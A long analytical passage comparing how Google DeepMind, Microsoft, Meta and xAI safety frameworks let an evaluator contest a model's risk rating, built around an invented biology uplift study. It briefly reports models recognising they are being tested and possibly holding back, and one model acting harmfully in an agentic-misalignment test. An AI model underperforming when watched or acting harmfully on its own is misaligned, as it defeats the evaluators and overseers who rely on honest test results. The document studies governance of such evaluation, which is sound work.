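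The Launch Review forum is the most likely counterpart to the committee in the invented case. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a February account of how the company governs AI, describes it as the forum that "approves model releases". It can presumably also refuse them, which makes it the only one of the five with a published power over releases in general. The forum may be the "appropriate governance function" of version 3.1, but Google does not say so. Google also does not explain whether the forum's members would reopen a finding by evaluators that a model falls below every threshold, or accept it and look only at other risks.

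Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page describes the Responsibility and Safety Council as a longstanding internal review group. In March 2026 its co-chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility. The council evaluates work against the AI Principles, "advising and partnering with" research and product teams on the most important projects. In a December post about its work with the UK's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind (2025) said that the council also monitors emerging risks and reviews ethics and safety assessments. The lead's study seems like something the council might review. The council may be able to change product teams' minds, but it is unclear whether it can stop them.

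The AGI Safety Council, led by Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company and its chief AGI scientist, is closer to the subject. In an April post on AGI, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that the council analyses AGI risk and best practices and recommends safety measures. Legg could probably follow an argument about confidence intervals, while the person who answers a compliance hotline might not. But the council's remit is extreme risks from powerful future systems, and it is unclear whether that covers a chatbot that helps novices with one stage of a biological task.

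The AGI Futures Council, which includes members of Alphabet's board, advises the board and management on long-term questions, including technical safety priorities, international standards and ways of spreading the benefits of AGI. An objection could go no higher than the council, but this one is unlikely to reach it, because Google has not indicated that the council reviews individual models or hears from individual employees.

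Google has replaced such bodies before. In 2023, Google DeepMind relied on a Responsible AI Council for oversight, according to AGORA's summary of the company's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023). In March 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) announced a council of outside advisers to complement Google's internal governance. Google employees petitioned against one of its members, and Google dissolved the council nine days after the announcement, saying it could not function as intended "in the current environment". The petition is a rare case of staff opposition quickly changing a decision about AI governance at Google, though it concerned a council's membership, and employees made their case in public.

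The management line above these bodies changed in August 2026. *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a message to staff from Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis, announced that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and hand its daily running to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who reports to Pichai, Google's chief executive. Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini model development, frontier research and the Gemini app. If "escalation" means going up the management line, the lead's objection would end up with Kavukcuoglu, who is responsible for getting the next Gemini model out. He may still judge it fairly, but the separate risk executive that the EU Code suggests would not have this conflict.

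### The release of Gemini 4 Argon

Release decisions can follow one another quickly, as they did for Gemini 4 Argon, Google's most powerful model when it came out. According to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Google announced on 30 September that it would withhold the model from the public for the time being and give access only to a limited group. Google opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

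Restricting the model first was cautious, and the wider release was a separate decision to accept more exposure. Under version 3.1, the scope of a release is one factor in residual risk, so an evaluator could reasonably have supported the limited release and opposed the general one. That evaluator would have had nine weekdays between the two announcements to object, which is less time than even the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's new, faster procedure allows. A company that releases models at this pace would need a shorter process, perhaps a signed two-page objection and a written reply within a few days.

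On the day of Gemini 4 Argon's general release, Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced Google's approach to the model's safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the assessment under the framework. Its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has separate sections on threat modelling, the Critical Capability Level, the Tracked Capability Level and independent external testing. No section heading in that chapter refers to approval or to disagreement among Google's own evaluators.

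Headings are only weak evidence of what a chapter contains, but they show where a disclosure could go. The section on the Critical Capability Level could state that one member of the evaluation team thought the model had reached that level and that the reviewing body disagreed. That would be enough for a yes on the test's fifth question. Google already includes outside testers in the chapter, so readers are used to seeing more than one assessment of the same model.

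The company's other publications follow a similar pattern. In the *Progress Report*, Google describes its report on Gemini 3, the previous generation, as documenting why "we ultimately deemed it safe to deploy". Readers learn the company's reasons, but "we" could mean the Launch Review forum, a council or a single executive. Each model also has a shorter document called a model card, which summarises the full report's results, according to Google DeepMind's framework page. A model card would therefore also omit any disagreement that the full report left out.

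### Reporting channels for all Google staff

An evaluator who has no way to object through the framework can use the channels Google provides for its whole workforce. In its public code of conduct, Google asks employees to speak up if they see something they think is not right. They can go to a manager, human resources or an ethics and compliance helpline. Google also forbids retaliation against people who report possible violations of the code, company policy or the law.

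This kind of retaliation protection is broader than SB 53's, since it is not limited to safety staff or catastrophic risk. It also covers breaches of company policy, and the Frontier Safety Framework is arguably such a policy. If the committee had released the model without the assessment the framework requires, the lead could have reported a violation and expected protection. But the lead's complaint is that the committee judged wrongly, and a compliance helpline is not meant to decide that.

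Covered employees in California can also use SB 53's anonymous process, but it may be too slow. If the evaluator in the Argon example had sent a report on 1 October, the company could have passed it to the directors after the general release and still met the law's quarterly deadline.

### Disputes that became public

The latest known dispute is about the people who carry out the assessments. According to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), Google planned to move a responsibility team of about 90 people from Google DeepMind to Google's global affairs organisation in early September, bringing it closer to the company's lobbying and policy work. Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), a report for the Russian technology site iXBT, described the team as specialists who assess Gemini's risks, including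 chemical, biological and nuclear threats. People inside the company worried that the team would become less independent and less able to spot dangers in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reports a fear about access.

Access is probably the more serious worry for an evaluator. A team outside Google DeepMind may hear about a new model later or find it harder to get an unreleased version for testing. Evaluators' independence could increase or decrease. Those who no longer report to the people building Gemini may find it easier to deliver bad results. But the managers of a global affairs organisation spend their time persuading governments that the company is responsible, and they may not welcome a written record that a safety expert disagreed.

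If the evaluation lead belongs to this team, the move also lengthens the route from an objection to a decision, because the lead would now work for global affairs while the Launch Review forum, which approves the release, is at Google DeepMind. A determined head of global affairs could press the objection with more authority than a DeepMind manager could. Without such help, the lead would be writing to a forum that the framework does not oblige to reply.

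An earlier dispute concerned military use of the company's models. TIME reported in August 2024 that nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees had signed a letter that May asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations and set up a new governance body to prevent future military use. According to TIME, Lila Ibrahim told a staff meeting in June that Google DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that Google's cloud customers had to follow its terms of service. Google told the magazine that it complied with its AI Principles. Some staff said they had received no meaningful response.

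The exchange gives some evidence of how the company handles a collective objection, although the letter was not about a capability threshold. A senior person who co-chairs the Responsibility and Safety Council answered staff orally at a meeting, and the public knows about the answer only because someone showed notes to a journalist. The signatories wanted a body responsible for considering such questions, which suggests that they did not think the existing councils were doing so.

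The June 2024 open letter about confidentiality agreements also went outside the company. The public cases are mostly ones in which staff had given up on persuading anyone privately, so they do not show that internal objections at Google DeepMind always fail. If an evaluator persuaded the Launch Review forum to delay a model, neither side would have much reason to tell a newspaper.

### Where the lead's objection stops

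The answer to all five questions is no for version 3.1, though a generous reader might count a related provision on two of them. The "escalation procedures" might take an objection to someone outside the committee or above it, but the text does not say that staff can use them. Google DeepMind also says it may draw on a "record of adherence to the framework" when it reviews the framework each year. That record would show that the committee carried out the assessment, but it would not have to show that the person who ran the study disagreed with the result.

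In the invented case, the evaluation lead's objection stops being visible once the committee finds that the model has reached neither level. Until then, the lead takes part as the person who ran the study and as an expert whom the company may consult. After that, the framework requires no residual risk assessment, safety case or approval from the governance function, so no later document has to include the objection. The Launch Review forum must still approve the release, and a member might ask whether anyone disagreed. If nobody asks, the safety report can include both figures, 62% and 41%, along with the committee's conclusion, and a reader would assume that the lead agreed with it.

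## Microsoft's reporting channel and its record of evaluators' doubts

Microsoft comes closer to having a staff objection provision than Google DeepMind does. It encourages every employee to report concerns about its framework, and it requires each evaluation to include a statement of any doubts about the test. But nobody at Microsoft has to attach an objection to the release recommendation, answer it or disclose it.

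Microsoft's current framework is the *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2026. It replaced the first version, published in 2025, which was still in force when METR compiled its list in December 2025.

### From benchmark scores to the Executive Officers

Microsoft begins with a leading indicator assessment, a set of benchmarks for general abilities such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. It runs them at several points in training, before deployment, and then at least every six months. It does this to save the more demanding tests for models that stand out.

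A model that shows "frontier capabilities" gets a deeper capability assessment. The uplift study in the invented case would happen at this stage, so if a model's benchmark scores were unremarkable, a biologist who suspected it was dangerous might have no study to cite. The 2025 version defined frontier capabilities as a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one general ability, or performance beyond the frontier in most general abilities. The 2026 version keeps the phrase but drops the definition, which makes it harder to argue that Microsoft should have tested a particular model further.

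The deeper assessment produces a score of low, medium, high or critical for each dangerous capability. Microsoft may deploy a model with appropriate safeguards if it scores low or medium. A model that scores high or critical needs further review and mitigations until a new evaluation puts it at low or medium. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot reduce the risk enough.

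The documentation and a recommendation to deploy then go to the "Executive Officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance program (or their delegates)". The people making the recommendation must argue that the risk is low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the residual risk, and that the safeguards and documentation make deployment secure and trustworthy. The officers make the final decision and must also assess whether those people tried in good faith to find out what the model can do.

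Microsoft does not name these officers in the framework. They may include Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, who together lead its Responsible AI Council. A delegate could be much more junior, and the framework does not bar the officers from delegating to someone who helped set the score.

This last step is better for the evaluation lead than Google DeepMind's framework, which requires nothing further once a model is found to be below both levels. Microsoft's wording appears to send every model that has had a deeper assessment to the officers, including one that scored medium. A lead who lost the argument about the score could therefore still try to influence the officers' decision.

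### The uplift study under Microsoft's thresholds

Microsoft's thresholds for biological weapons depend on the skill of the person the model helps. For a known weapon, the high-risk threshold covers help to a medium-skilled person, such as someone with a science education. The critical threshold, which is the highest, applies when the model "significantly lowers the barriers" for a low-skilled person. The participants in the invented study were novices, so the lead might have to argue for the critical level based on a 21-point gain on one task.

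The committee could reply that both definitions require help with developing and delivering a weapon, which goes well beyond the task. It might settle on medium. But Microsoft defines medium by the help a model gives an expert with a doctorate, and the study tested no experts.

The dispute about the control group also comes up earlier than it would at Google DeepMind. When Microsoft scores a model, it may consider how much the model adds to the tools already available, including models anyone can download. The committee could therefore cite a rival's model to justify the medium score itself. In the 2025 version, Microsoft wrote that the results of this wider assessment "then inform" the determination. They now "may also inform" it, so the lead may not know whether the comparison affected the score unless the committee explains its reasoning.

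### What the statement of doubts covers

Every evaluation write-up must set out the method, the results and the assumptions about the model. It must also state how robust the method is and "any concerns about the effectiveness or validity of the evaluation".

The lead, however, thinks the study is sound and the committee has misread it. An honest statement from the lead would mention the small groups, the wide confidence interval and the narrow task, and the committee could cite all three in support of a medium score. The record would then include the limitations the lead disclosed but might omit the lead's conclusion.

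The statement is also part of the evaluation, which comes before the score, so the lead cannot use it to object to the committee's decision. The lead may be able to work around this, because in 2026 Microsoft added "assumptions underlying the evaluation" to what the statement must cover. The lead could write there, before the results came in, that the team would treat a gain of 15 points as meaningful. Anyone who later read both documents would see that the committee had used a different standard, although the committee would not have to explain why.

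The statement is much more useful to an evaluator with the opposite complaint, such as one whose test found little danger but who suspects that the model recognised the test and held back. This concern is about validity, so it belongs in the write-up even if everyone else is happy with the result.

It is less clear whether the officers would read it. They receive "documentation regarding" the assessments, which could mean the full write-ups or a summary. The recommendation is an argument for deployment and does not have to include arguments against it. The good-faith check gives the officers a reason to ask whether anyone disagreed, but it would not settle the lead's case, because the committee was sincere.

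After the decision, Microsoft promises to publish information about the model's capabilities, limitations, evaluations and risk classification, taking care with hazardous and commercially sensitive details. Where applicable, it also discloses how outside experts took part. It does not promise to disclose disagreement among its own evaluators.

### The invitation to report concerns

In the framework's section on oversight, Microsoft encourages all employees to report "concerns relating to this framework and its implementation" through existing internal channels. It lets them report anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation.

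This is more specific than a general invitation to speak up. Scoring a model is part of implementing the framework, so the lead could report a disagreement about the score without alleging a danger or a violation, which a report under SB 53 would have to do. If SB 53 covers Microsoft, the company's duty to follow its own framework arguably includes keeping the promise about retaliation. But the framework does not specify who receives a report, how soon that person must reply, or whether the reply must address the lead's argument. Microsoft can also release the model while the report is pending.

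Microsoft says it revised the framework after the EU, California and New York had settled their rules for frontier models. Several of the changes affect what an evaluator can contest:

| Subject | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reports | Employees "have the ability to report concerns" | All employees "are encouraged to report concerns" |
| Statement of doubts | Robustness of the method and concerns about validity | The same, plus underlying assumptions |
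| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | After a material change in the deployed model's risk profile |
| Outside evaluators | Take part "as appropriate" | Internal experts independent of the development team decide whether to involve them |

The first version already included anonymity and protection from retaliation, so for staff who want to report something, the change is mostly in tone. Microsoft writes in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* that the revisions "do not reflect shifts in operational policy" and give greater transparency about internal reporting and other matters.

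That description is harder to reconcile with the new rule on repeat assessments. Under the old schedule, an evaluator whose objection failed in January could have raised it again at the next deeper assessment, no later than July. Now the deeper assessment is repeated only after somebody decides that the model's risk profile has changed. The general benchmarks still run every six months, but they do not test whether the model can help with biological weapons.

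### Trusted Technology Review

In November 2025, between the two versions of the framework, Microsoft added an option called Trusted Technology Review to its Integrity Portal, where staff report misconduct, legal and ethical concerns and security problems. This followed a dispute over a customer's use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The Guardian had reported in August that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, told employees on 25 September that the company had disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

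Employees had also protested against Israel's use of Microsoft's technology, including at the company's Build conference. Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud* reported that five had lost their jobs in connection with the protests. This may make some staff wary of a new invitation to raise concerns, although protesting at a company event is very different from filing a report.

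GeekWire, a technology news site, published the message in which Smith introduced the option. Employees can use it to report practices they believe "may violate the company's policies" on developing and deploying technology. They can remain anonymous, and the company's usual policy against retaliation applies. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* adds that a Trusted Technology group follows up on reports and passes them to other teams where appropriate. Microsoft planned to cover the option in its company-wide training for the 2027 financial year.

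The option probably covers some model determinations. A model release is a deployment of technology, and the framework is presumably a company policy, so an employee could report that a committee had skipped a required evaluation. The option does not cover the lead's professional disagreement, because the lead does not believe anyone violated a policy.

The option suits the kind of problem that led to it, in which Microsoft did not have the facts. Windows Central quotes Smith as saying that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. A reporting channel can help a company learn such facts, but in the invented case everyone already has the results. The lead could try another part of the portal, since the framework invites a wider range of concerns than this option does, but Microsoft has not publicly described a category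 for scientific disagreements.

### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

A public case tested Microsoft's reporting channels in 2024, almost a year before the company published the framework. The case concerned offensive images rather than weapons, but it also involved an employee who thought a product was unsafe to offer and a company that disagreed.

In December 2023, Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, found a way around some of the safeguards in OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3 while testing it on his own initiative. Microsoft told him to report the flaw to OpenAI, and he did. He then posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to suspend the model. Jones wrote in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), a letter to a committee of Microsoft's board, that his manager passed on the legal department's demand that he delete the post.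 He complied, and says the department never told him why.

Jones also tried to get Microsoft to withdraw Copilot Designer, its own tool based on the model. He reported problems to the Office of Responsible AI, met senior managers responsible for the product and wrote an internal post that received more than 70,000 views. When Microsoft kept the tool available, he asked for warnings and a higher age rating on its Android app. On 6 March 2024 he wrote to the board committee and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

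O'Brien (2024), in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, reported that the FTC had confirmed receiving the letter. Microsoft said it appreciated Jones's testing and had recommended he use its "robust internal reporting channels". In a statement to CNBC, which Windows Central reproduced, the company said it encouraged employees to use those channels so it could "appropriately validate and test their concerns".

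Jones had already used at least one of them. By his account, the Office of Responsible AI took reports at an email address that forwarded to five employees. The office gave him no tracking number, and he knew of no deadline for a reply. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that the office did not forward reports about the product to the product's team. This is only Jones's account, but Microsoft's published replies did not address these details.

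The case was largely a professional disagreement, although Jones also warned of danger to the public. OpenAI had disclosed in October 2023 that the model could produce sexualised images of women that users had not asked for. Jones thought such faults made the tool unfit for general release, but Microsoft continued to offer it. He reached people outside the product team and met senior managers, which is more than the current framework promises the evaluation lead. But in his letter to the board, he mentions no written decision explaining why Microsoft thought the tool safe enough.

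Trusted Technology Review could fix one of the problems Jones described, because the group that runs it is supposed to pass reports on to the right team. Neither Smith's message nor Microsoft's later summary mentions a tracking number or a deadline.

### Figures on the use of the channels

Jones urged Microsoft to learn from how it handles security flaws, and the company still publishes far more information about those. *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report* (Lagonsin, 2026) covered the release of the company's third annual AI governance report at the start of September. In that report, Microsoft states that its Security Response Center received over 11,000 submissions in 2025 and that more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. A chart breaks the cases down by outcome and type, and shows that 28% turned out not to be vulnerabilities.

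Microsoft gives no comparable figures for how many employees reported a concern about AI or how many of those reports involved the framework, and it does not say whether any changed a decision. It does report that 99% of employees completed the latest training on its standards of business conduct, which suggests that most staff have heard of the reporting channels, but not that they use them. Microsoft also updated its whistleblower policy and process over the past year, partly "to address AI concerns", but does not describe the changes.

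The report counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, and more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses. It describes the release of MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose reasoning model that went first to selected customers and then to a public preview in August 2026. The account lists harmful content, agentic risks and cyber misuse among the risks the developers examined. It does not identify who approved the release or mention whether any evaluator objected.

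### The lead's options at Microsoft

For Microsoft, the answer to the first of the five questions is a qualified yes. An objection can leave the committee through the reporting channel, although the framework does not mention disagreement with a determination. The answer to the second is a partial yes at most, since the file must record doubts about the study but need not record an objection to the score. The answer to the other three is no. The framework is subject to board oversight, and Jones wrote to a board committee, but employees have no right to appeal to the board.

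In the invented case, the lead can include an interpretation of the results in the write-up before the committee meets, and can report a concern after the committee chooses a score of medium. The write-up may go to the Executive Officers while the report goes to whoever handles the portal, who does not have to forward it before the officers decide. If the officers see only a summary and the recommendation, they could approve the release without learning that the person who ran the study thought the score was too low.

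## Meta's planned reporting protocol and who receives the reports

Meta is planning a reporting channel for its safety framework, but it will cover only noncompliance and danger. Every report will eventually go to the two officials who make the determinations. The published text includes no separate way for an evaluator to object if they think those officials misjudged a result.

That text is Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026. It is version 2 of the document Meta previously called its Frontier AI Framework.

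### Two officials make the determinations

Meta first tests a model without safeguards. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk then assign it one of three risk thresholds: critical, high, or moderate or lower. A model is high risk if deploying it "could substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, a chain of real-world events that may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Meta will deploy a high-risk model only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

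Next, the "relevant research and/or product teams" review the residual risk assessment, with other reviewers as needed. Under section 2.1.3 of the framework, the Chief AI Officer "or" the Director then asks for more testing, requires more safeguards or approves the model. Section 2.3, however, requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment. Perhaps the Director approves routine releases on the Chief AI Officer's behalf, but Meta does not explain how the two sections fit together.

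In the invented case, if the Director can approve a release alone, the evaluation lead could at least ask the Chief AI Officer to overrule that approval, but if the Chief AI Officer must approve every release, the process gives the lead nobody higher to ask. Either way, the two officials have already assigned the threshold together, so neither would be new to the question of whether 21 points is enough.

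The framework identifies the officials only by title. Fortune (2026) identified Alexandr Wang as Chief AI Officer in April. The Director works under the Chief AI Officer, who must also ensure that the Director has enough staff, money and computing power. A Director who thought a model was high risk might therefore have to argue with the person who controls those resources. The framework has no rule for what happens if they disagree.

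### The uplift study under Meta's thresholds

The invented study of novices fits well with one of Meta's threat scenarios, in which small groups with low or moderate skill learn enough to "succeed at complex chemical or biological workflows".

The control group is a bigger problem here than at Google DeepMind, which measures uplift against a baseline without generative AI. Meta defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have existing resources, including "existing AI models". If the lead's control group had no chatbot, the officials could say that the study did not measure what the framework asks for. (Meta does use a baseline without general-purpose AI when it chooses which catastrophes the framework covers, but that is a separate step.)

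Suppose the lead repeats the study, gives the control group a rival's chatbot, and the gap falls from 21 points to 8. If the group sizes and the spread of scores stayed the same, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −8 to 24 points. The officials could reasonably say that the study no longer shows any uplift.

The lead would still have a good reply, because Meta describes its evaluations as "designed to validate the absence of risk", and an interval that reaches 24 points does not show that risk is absent. Meta has applied this cautious standard to a real model. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, rated Muse Spark high risk before safeguards because Meta could not rule out a substantial contribution to a chemical or biological threat scenario.

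The officials could answer that no small study can rule out every contribution, so almost any model would be high risk under the lead's reading. They could also point out that Meta prefers to compare results with a level of performance, such as an expert's, that would remove a real obstacle for an attacker. A novice who averages 62% may still be well below that level.

A larger study might bring the two sides closer to agreement. With about 75 people in each group instead of 20, the margin of error would fall from 16 points to 8. The officials can order further testing at the deployment stage, so the lead could reasonably ask them for a larger study, but they don't have to agree or explain a refusal. Once they settle on a risk rating of moderate or lower, Meta considers the model safe for broad deployment without specific safeguards against the framework's threat scenarios.

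A cybersecurity evaluator would have firmer rules. Meta's example of a cutoff is a 75% chance of solving simple hacking challenges within ten attempts. A model that reaches the cutoff in any category is provisionally high risk, and Meta will not deploy it until harder tests are complete. If Meta released it before then, the evaluator could report a clear breach. The rule also makes whoever wants to release the model bear the delay. Meta could extend the rule to disagreements by treating a model as provisionally high risk until someone answers an evaluator's signed objection.

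### What the protocol would cover

In one paragraph of its framework, Meta says it has a "comprehensive whistleblower and complaint policy" and "is developing further protocols" for reporting noncompliance with the framework or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The wording of the second category is very close to SB 53's. Meta plans to let employees report confidentially and, if they choose, anonymously, and to update them regularly on the status of the report and any steps taken to resolve the issue.

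Meta set no date for finishing the protocol. It promises to update the framework at least every twelve months, so the next version is due by April 2027. If SB 53 covers Meta as a large developer, the company has been required to have an anonymous process for such reports since January 2026. The whistleblower policy may already provide one, but the framework does not describe what that policy covers. If the policy is open to any concern, the lead could use it to submit the objection, though Meta might not have to answer.

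The promised protection against retaliation is narrower than the protocol. It covers employees who report noncompliance in good faith or who "decline to engage in unlawful conduct". The second part would help an evaluator who refused an order to falsify results, if doing so would be illegal. But the wording does not mention employees who report a danger without alleging noncompliance. This may just be loose drafting, which Meta could correct in the finished protocol.

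The lead's professional disagreement fits neither kind of report. As under SB 53, the lead could present it as noncompliance, but the report would go to the Director and would accuse the Director of breaking the framework.

Under Microsoft's broader invitation to report concerns, the lead could at least describe the dispute honestly. Meta could adopt similar wording before it finishes the protocol.

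### Reports about the people who receive them

All reports will "ultimately" go to the internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director. One practical reason to include the two officials is that they can order more tests or hold a model back. An investigator who found that an engineer had skipped an evaluation would need to tell them anyway.

The arrangement is much worse for a report about the officials themselves. The Director is responsible for risk assessments, applying safeguards and producing the public reports on each model, so many breaches of the framework would be failures in the Director's own area. SB 53 excludes accused officers and directors when a company shares reports with its leadership, but Meta's description of the protocol contains no such exception.

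Even if a report were anonymous, the Director could probably tell from the details of the uplift study who had written it. An employee who expects to be identified may decide not to report, especially if the Director has a say in promotions.

The governance function is the only recipient that does not make the determinations. Meta describes it as a team that periodically reviews risk management and oversees product teams' compliance, with enough access and resources to do so. It could receive reports first and remove identifying details. It could also investigate complaints about the two officials without involving them, and take unresolved cases to the board, which oversees the company's product and regulatory compliance. The word "ultimately" allows this because it does not require the officials to see a report immediately.

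Meta has not committed the function to any of these steps. The framework does not specify who supervises the function or whether the function can delay a release. If the function also answered to the Chief AI Officer, it would offset very little of the conflict.

A compliance team may be independent but still not qualified to judge the science in the lead's case. The team could ask a biologist and a statistician who had no part in the determination to review the dispute, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission appoints a panel. Meta could still leave the decision with the two officials.

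### What changed from the 2025 framework

In version 1.1 of its framework, Meta (2025) left the release decision to "a leadership team" and the final assessment of uplift to "senior-level decision-makers". The governance section did not mention staff reports or retaliation. Meta's change log for version 2 lists the reporting protocols, the retaliation protections and the naming of the two responsible officials among the key changes.

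Identifying the officials helps a lead evaluator even without a right to object, because the evaluator now knows whom to persuade. Google DeepMind, by contrast, removed the names of its councils. The drawback at Meta is that the same two people now also receive complaints.

The new definition of high risk is less clearly an improvement for the lead. In 2025, a high-risk model was one that "significantly enhances performance on key capabilities or tasks" needed to cause a catastrophe. An uplift study measures that fairly directly. Under version 2, the model must be capable of being "a material factor" in the outcome, so someone has to connect a score on one task to a possible attack. But because the definition says "could", the lead can argue from a possibility, as Meta did with Muse Spark.

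### What the preparedness reports disclose

Meta promises to publish a preparedness report for each widely released frontier model. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which announced version 2 of Meta's framework on 8 April, said these reports would give the reasons for deployment decisions and the limitations the company was still working on. The framework says they will also detail the "internal governance processes that recommended the model for deployment". A full account of those processes could mention an evaluator's disagreement, but Meta does not promise to include dissent.

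The Muse Spark report has the fullest account of a decision. Meta identifies the Chief AI Officer and the Director as the "key decision-makers" on the risk thresholds and says they consulted the Legal, Policy, Risk and Compliance teams. This review "resulted in alignment on deployment scope" and in sign-off on the thresholds. That agreement may have existed from the start, or someone may have objected and then given way. Meta also does not say whether the evaluators had to agree, although their team helped write the report.

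Later reports contain less about who decided:

| Model | Date of report | Decision-makers identified | Risk before safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 28 April 2026 | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | High for chemical and biological threats |
| Muse Spark Contemplating | 3 June 2026 | "Such as" the same two officials | Unchanged |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July 2026 | None | High for cyberattacks as well, or at least not ruled out |

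None of the three governance sections mentions an internal objection. The June document, Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), does describe a decision that an evaluator might have contested. The model coordinates several agents to work on hard problems, but Meta did not repeat Muse Spark's cyberattack tests on it. Meta assumed the results would be the same because users could reach the new model only through a chat interface without the tools needed for an attack. That argument is sensible, but a cybersecurity specialist might want a second opinion on it.

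Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) covers the July release, which had higher stakes because outside developers could build the model into their own software and it scored 92.9% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, up from 65.4% for the original Muse Spark. Yet the governance section is a single paragraph that refers to "oversight and decision-making processes" without describing them. The report also has a section on asking the model for feedback about its training and deployment, including in interviews before release. Meta could reasonably also publish a few lines on what its evaluators thought.

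Meta is willing to publish awkward findings when they come from outsiders. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception and related behaviour, found that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed, meaning that the model often recognised that it was being tested. Meta reported this along with its own follow-up, which found that this awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them related to dangerous capabilities or launch decisions. Meta could publish an internal objection in the same way, with the company's response and without the evaluator's name.

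One Muse Spark result shows what such a disclosure might add. Muse Spark acted harmfully 47.7% of the time on Agentic Misalignment, a test of whether a model does so when working on its own. The rival models GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0%. Meta's framework gives 50% as an example of the highest acceptable score for a model with certain capabilities. Meta judged the result acceptable but worth monitoring, and noted that its chat product did not yet give the model the freedom to act that the test assumed. An evaluator could accept all that and still think the limit was far too high, but readers of the published account could not tell whether anyone had argued this.

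### Where the lead's objection stops at Meta

For version 2, the answer to all five questions is no. The first comes closest to a yes because the planned protocol would bring some reports to a governance team separate from the two decision-makers, but it does not cover professional disagreement. Regular updates on a report's status are not a reply to its argument, and employees have no stated right to take a dispute to the board.

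The lead's best chance to object comes before the deployment decision, when the relevant research team reviews the residual risk assessment. The lead may be able to argue for safeguards or a larger study during that review. But the framework does not require anyone to write the argument down, and the officials can approve the model without replying to it.

Meta promises to update a preparedness report promptly if changed circumstances materially alter its risk assessment, so a larger study that confirmed the uplift might lead to a correction after release. The lead might also be able to raise the concern again when Meta assesses its next model, which may come soon. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced a more capable series on 12 October, about three months after the Muse Spark 1.1 report. In either case, the lead would need permission and money for the larger study from the same officials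 who rejected the first result.

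## xAI's reporting promise and its removal from the 2026 text

In 2025 xAI, the SpaceX subsidiary that makes the Grok chatbot, promised to let employees report breaches of its safety framework anonymously and without retaliation. The framework it issued in 2026, less than three months after Meta announced plans for a reporting protocol, does not contain this promise. That framework, which took effect on 30 June, also does not identify who decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so an evaluator who disagrees with the decision cannot tell from the text whom to contact.

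### The promise from August 2025 to June 2026

In its Risk Management Framework of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) wrote that it would allow employees to "anonymously report concerns about nonadherence, with protections from retaliation". The sentence came from a February 2025 draft, in which xAI (2025) had written "noncompliance" instead of "nonadherence". On 30 December, xAI (2025) renamed the document the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework and changed "we will allow" to "we allow". SB 53 took effect two days later and required large developers to run an anonymous channel, so xAI may have set one up in the meantime.

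In all three versions, the promise oddly appears in a list of information that xAI "may publish". The same list includes a survey of employees about future developments in AI, such as gains in capability. Such a survey could show that staff expected faster progress than the company admitted in public, but it would not cover whether they thought a particular determination was right.

In the three versions, xAI also noted that employees have whistleblower protections if they raise concerns with government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. This probably described rights that staff already had under the law, but it was still useful to employees who did not know about them.

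xAI (2026) dropped all of these sentences from its June 2026 framework and added one item about staff, "Employee escalation", to a list of ways to detect critical incidents and imminent threats.

| Subject | February 2025 (draft) | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous staff reports of breaches | "Will allow" | "Will allow" | "Allow" | Not mentioned |
| Whistleblower protections for reports to government | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
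| Staff survey | Listed | Listed | Listed | Not mentioned |
| Risk owners | One each for weapons of mass destruction, cyber and loss of control | Areas not specified | Also carry out periodic audits | No audits mentioned |
| Release criterion for biology and chemistry | Example benchmark scores | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | Same | No figure |
| Staff as a source of warnings | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "Employee escalation" |

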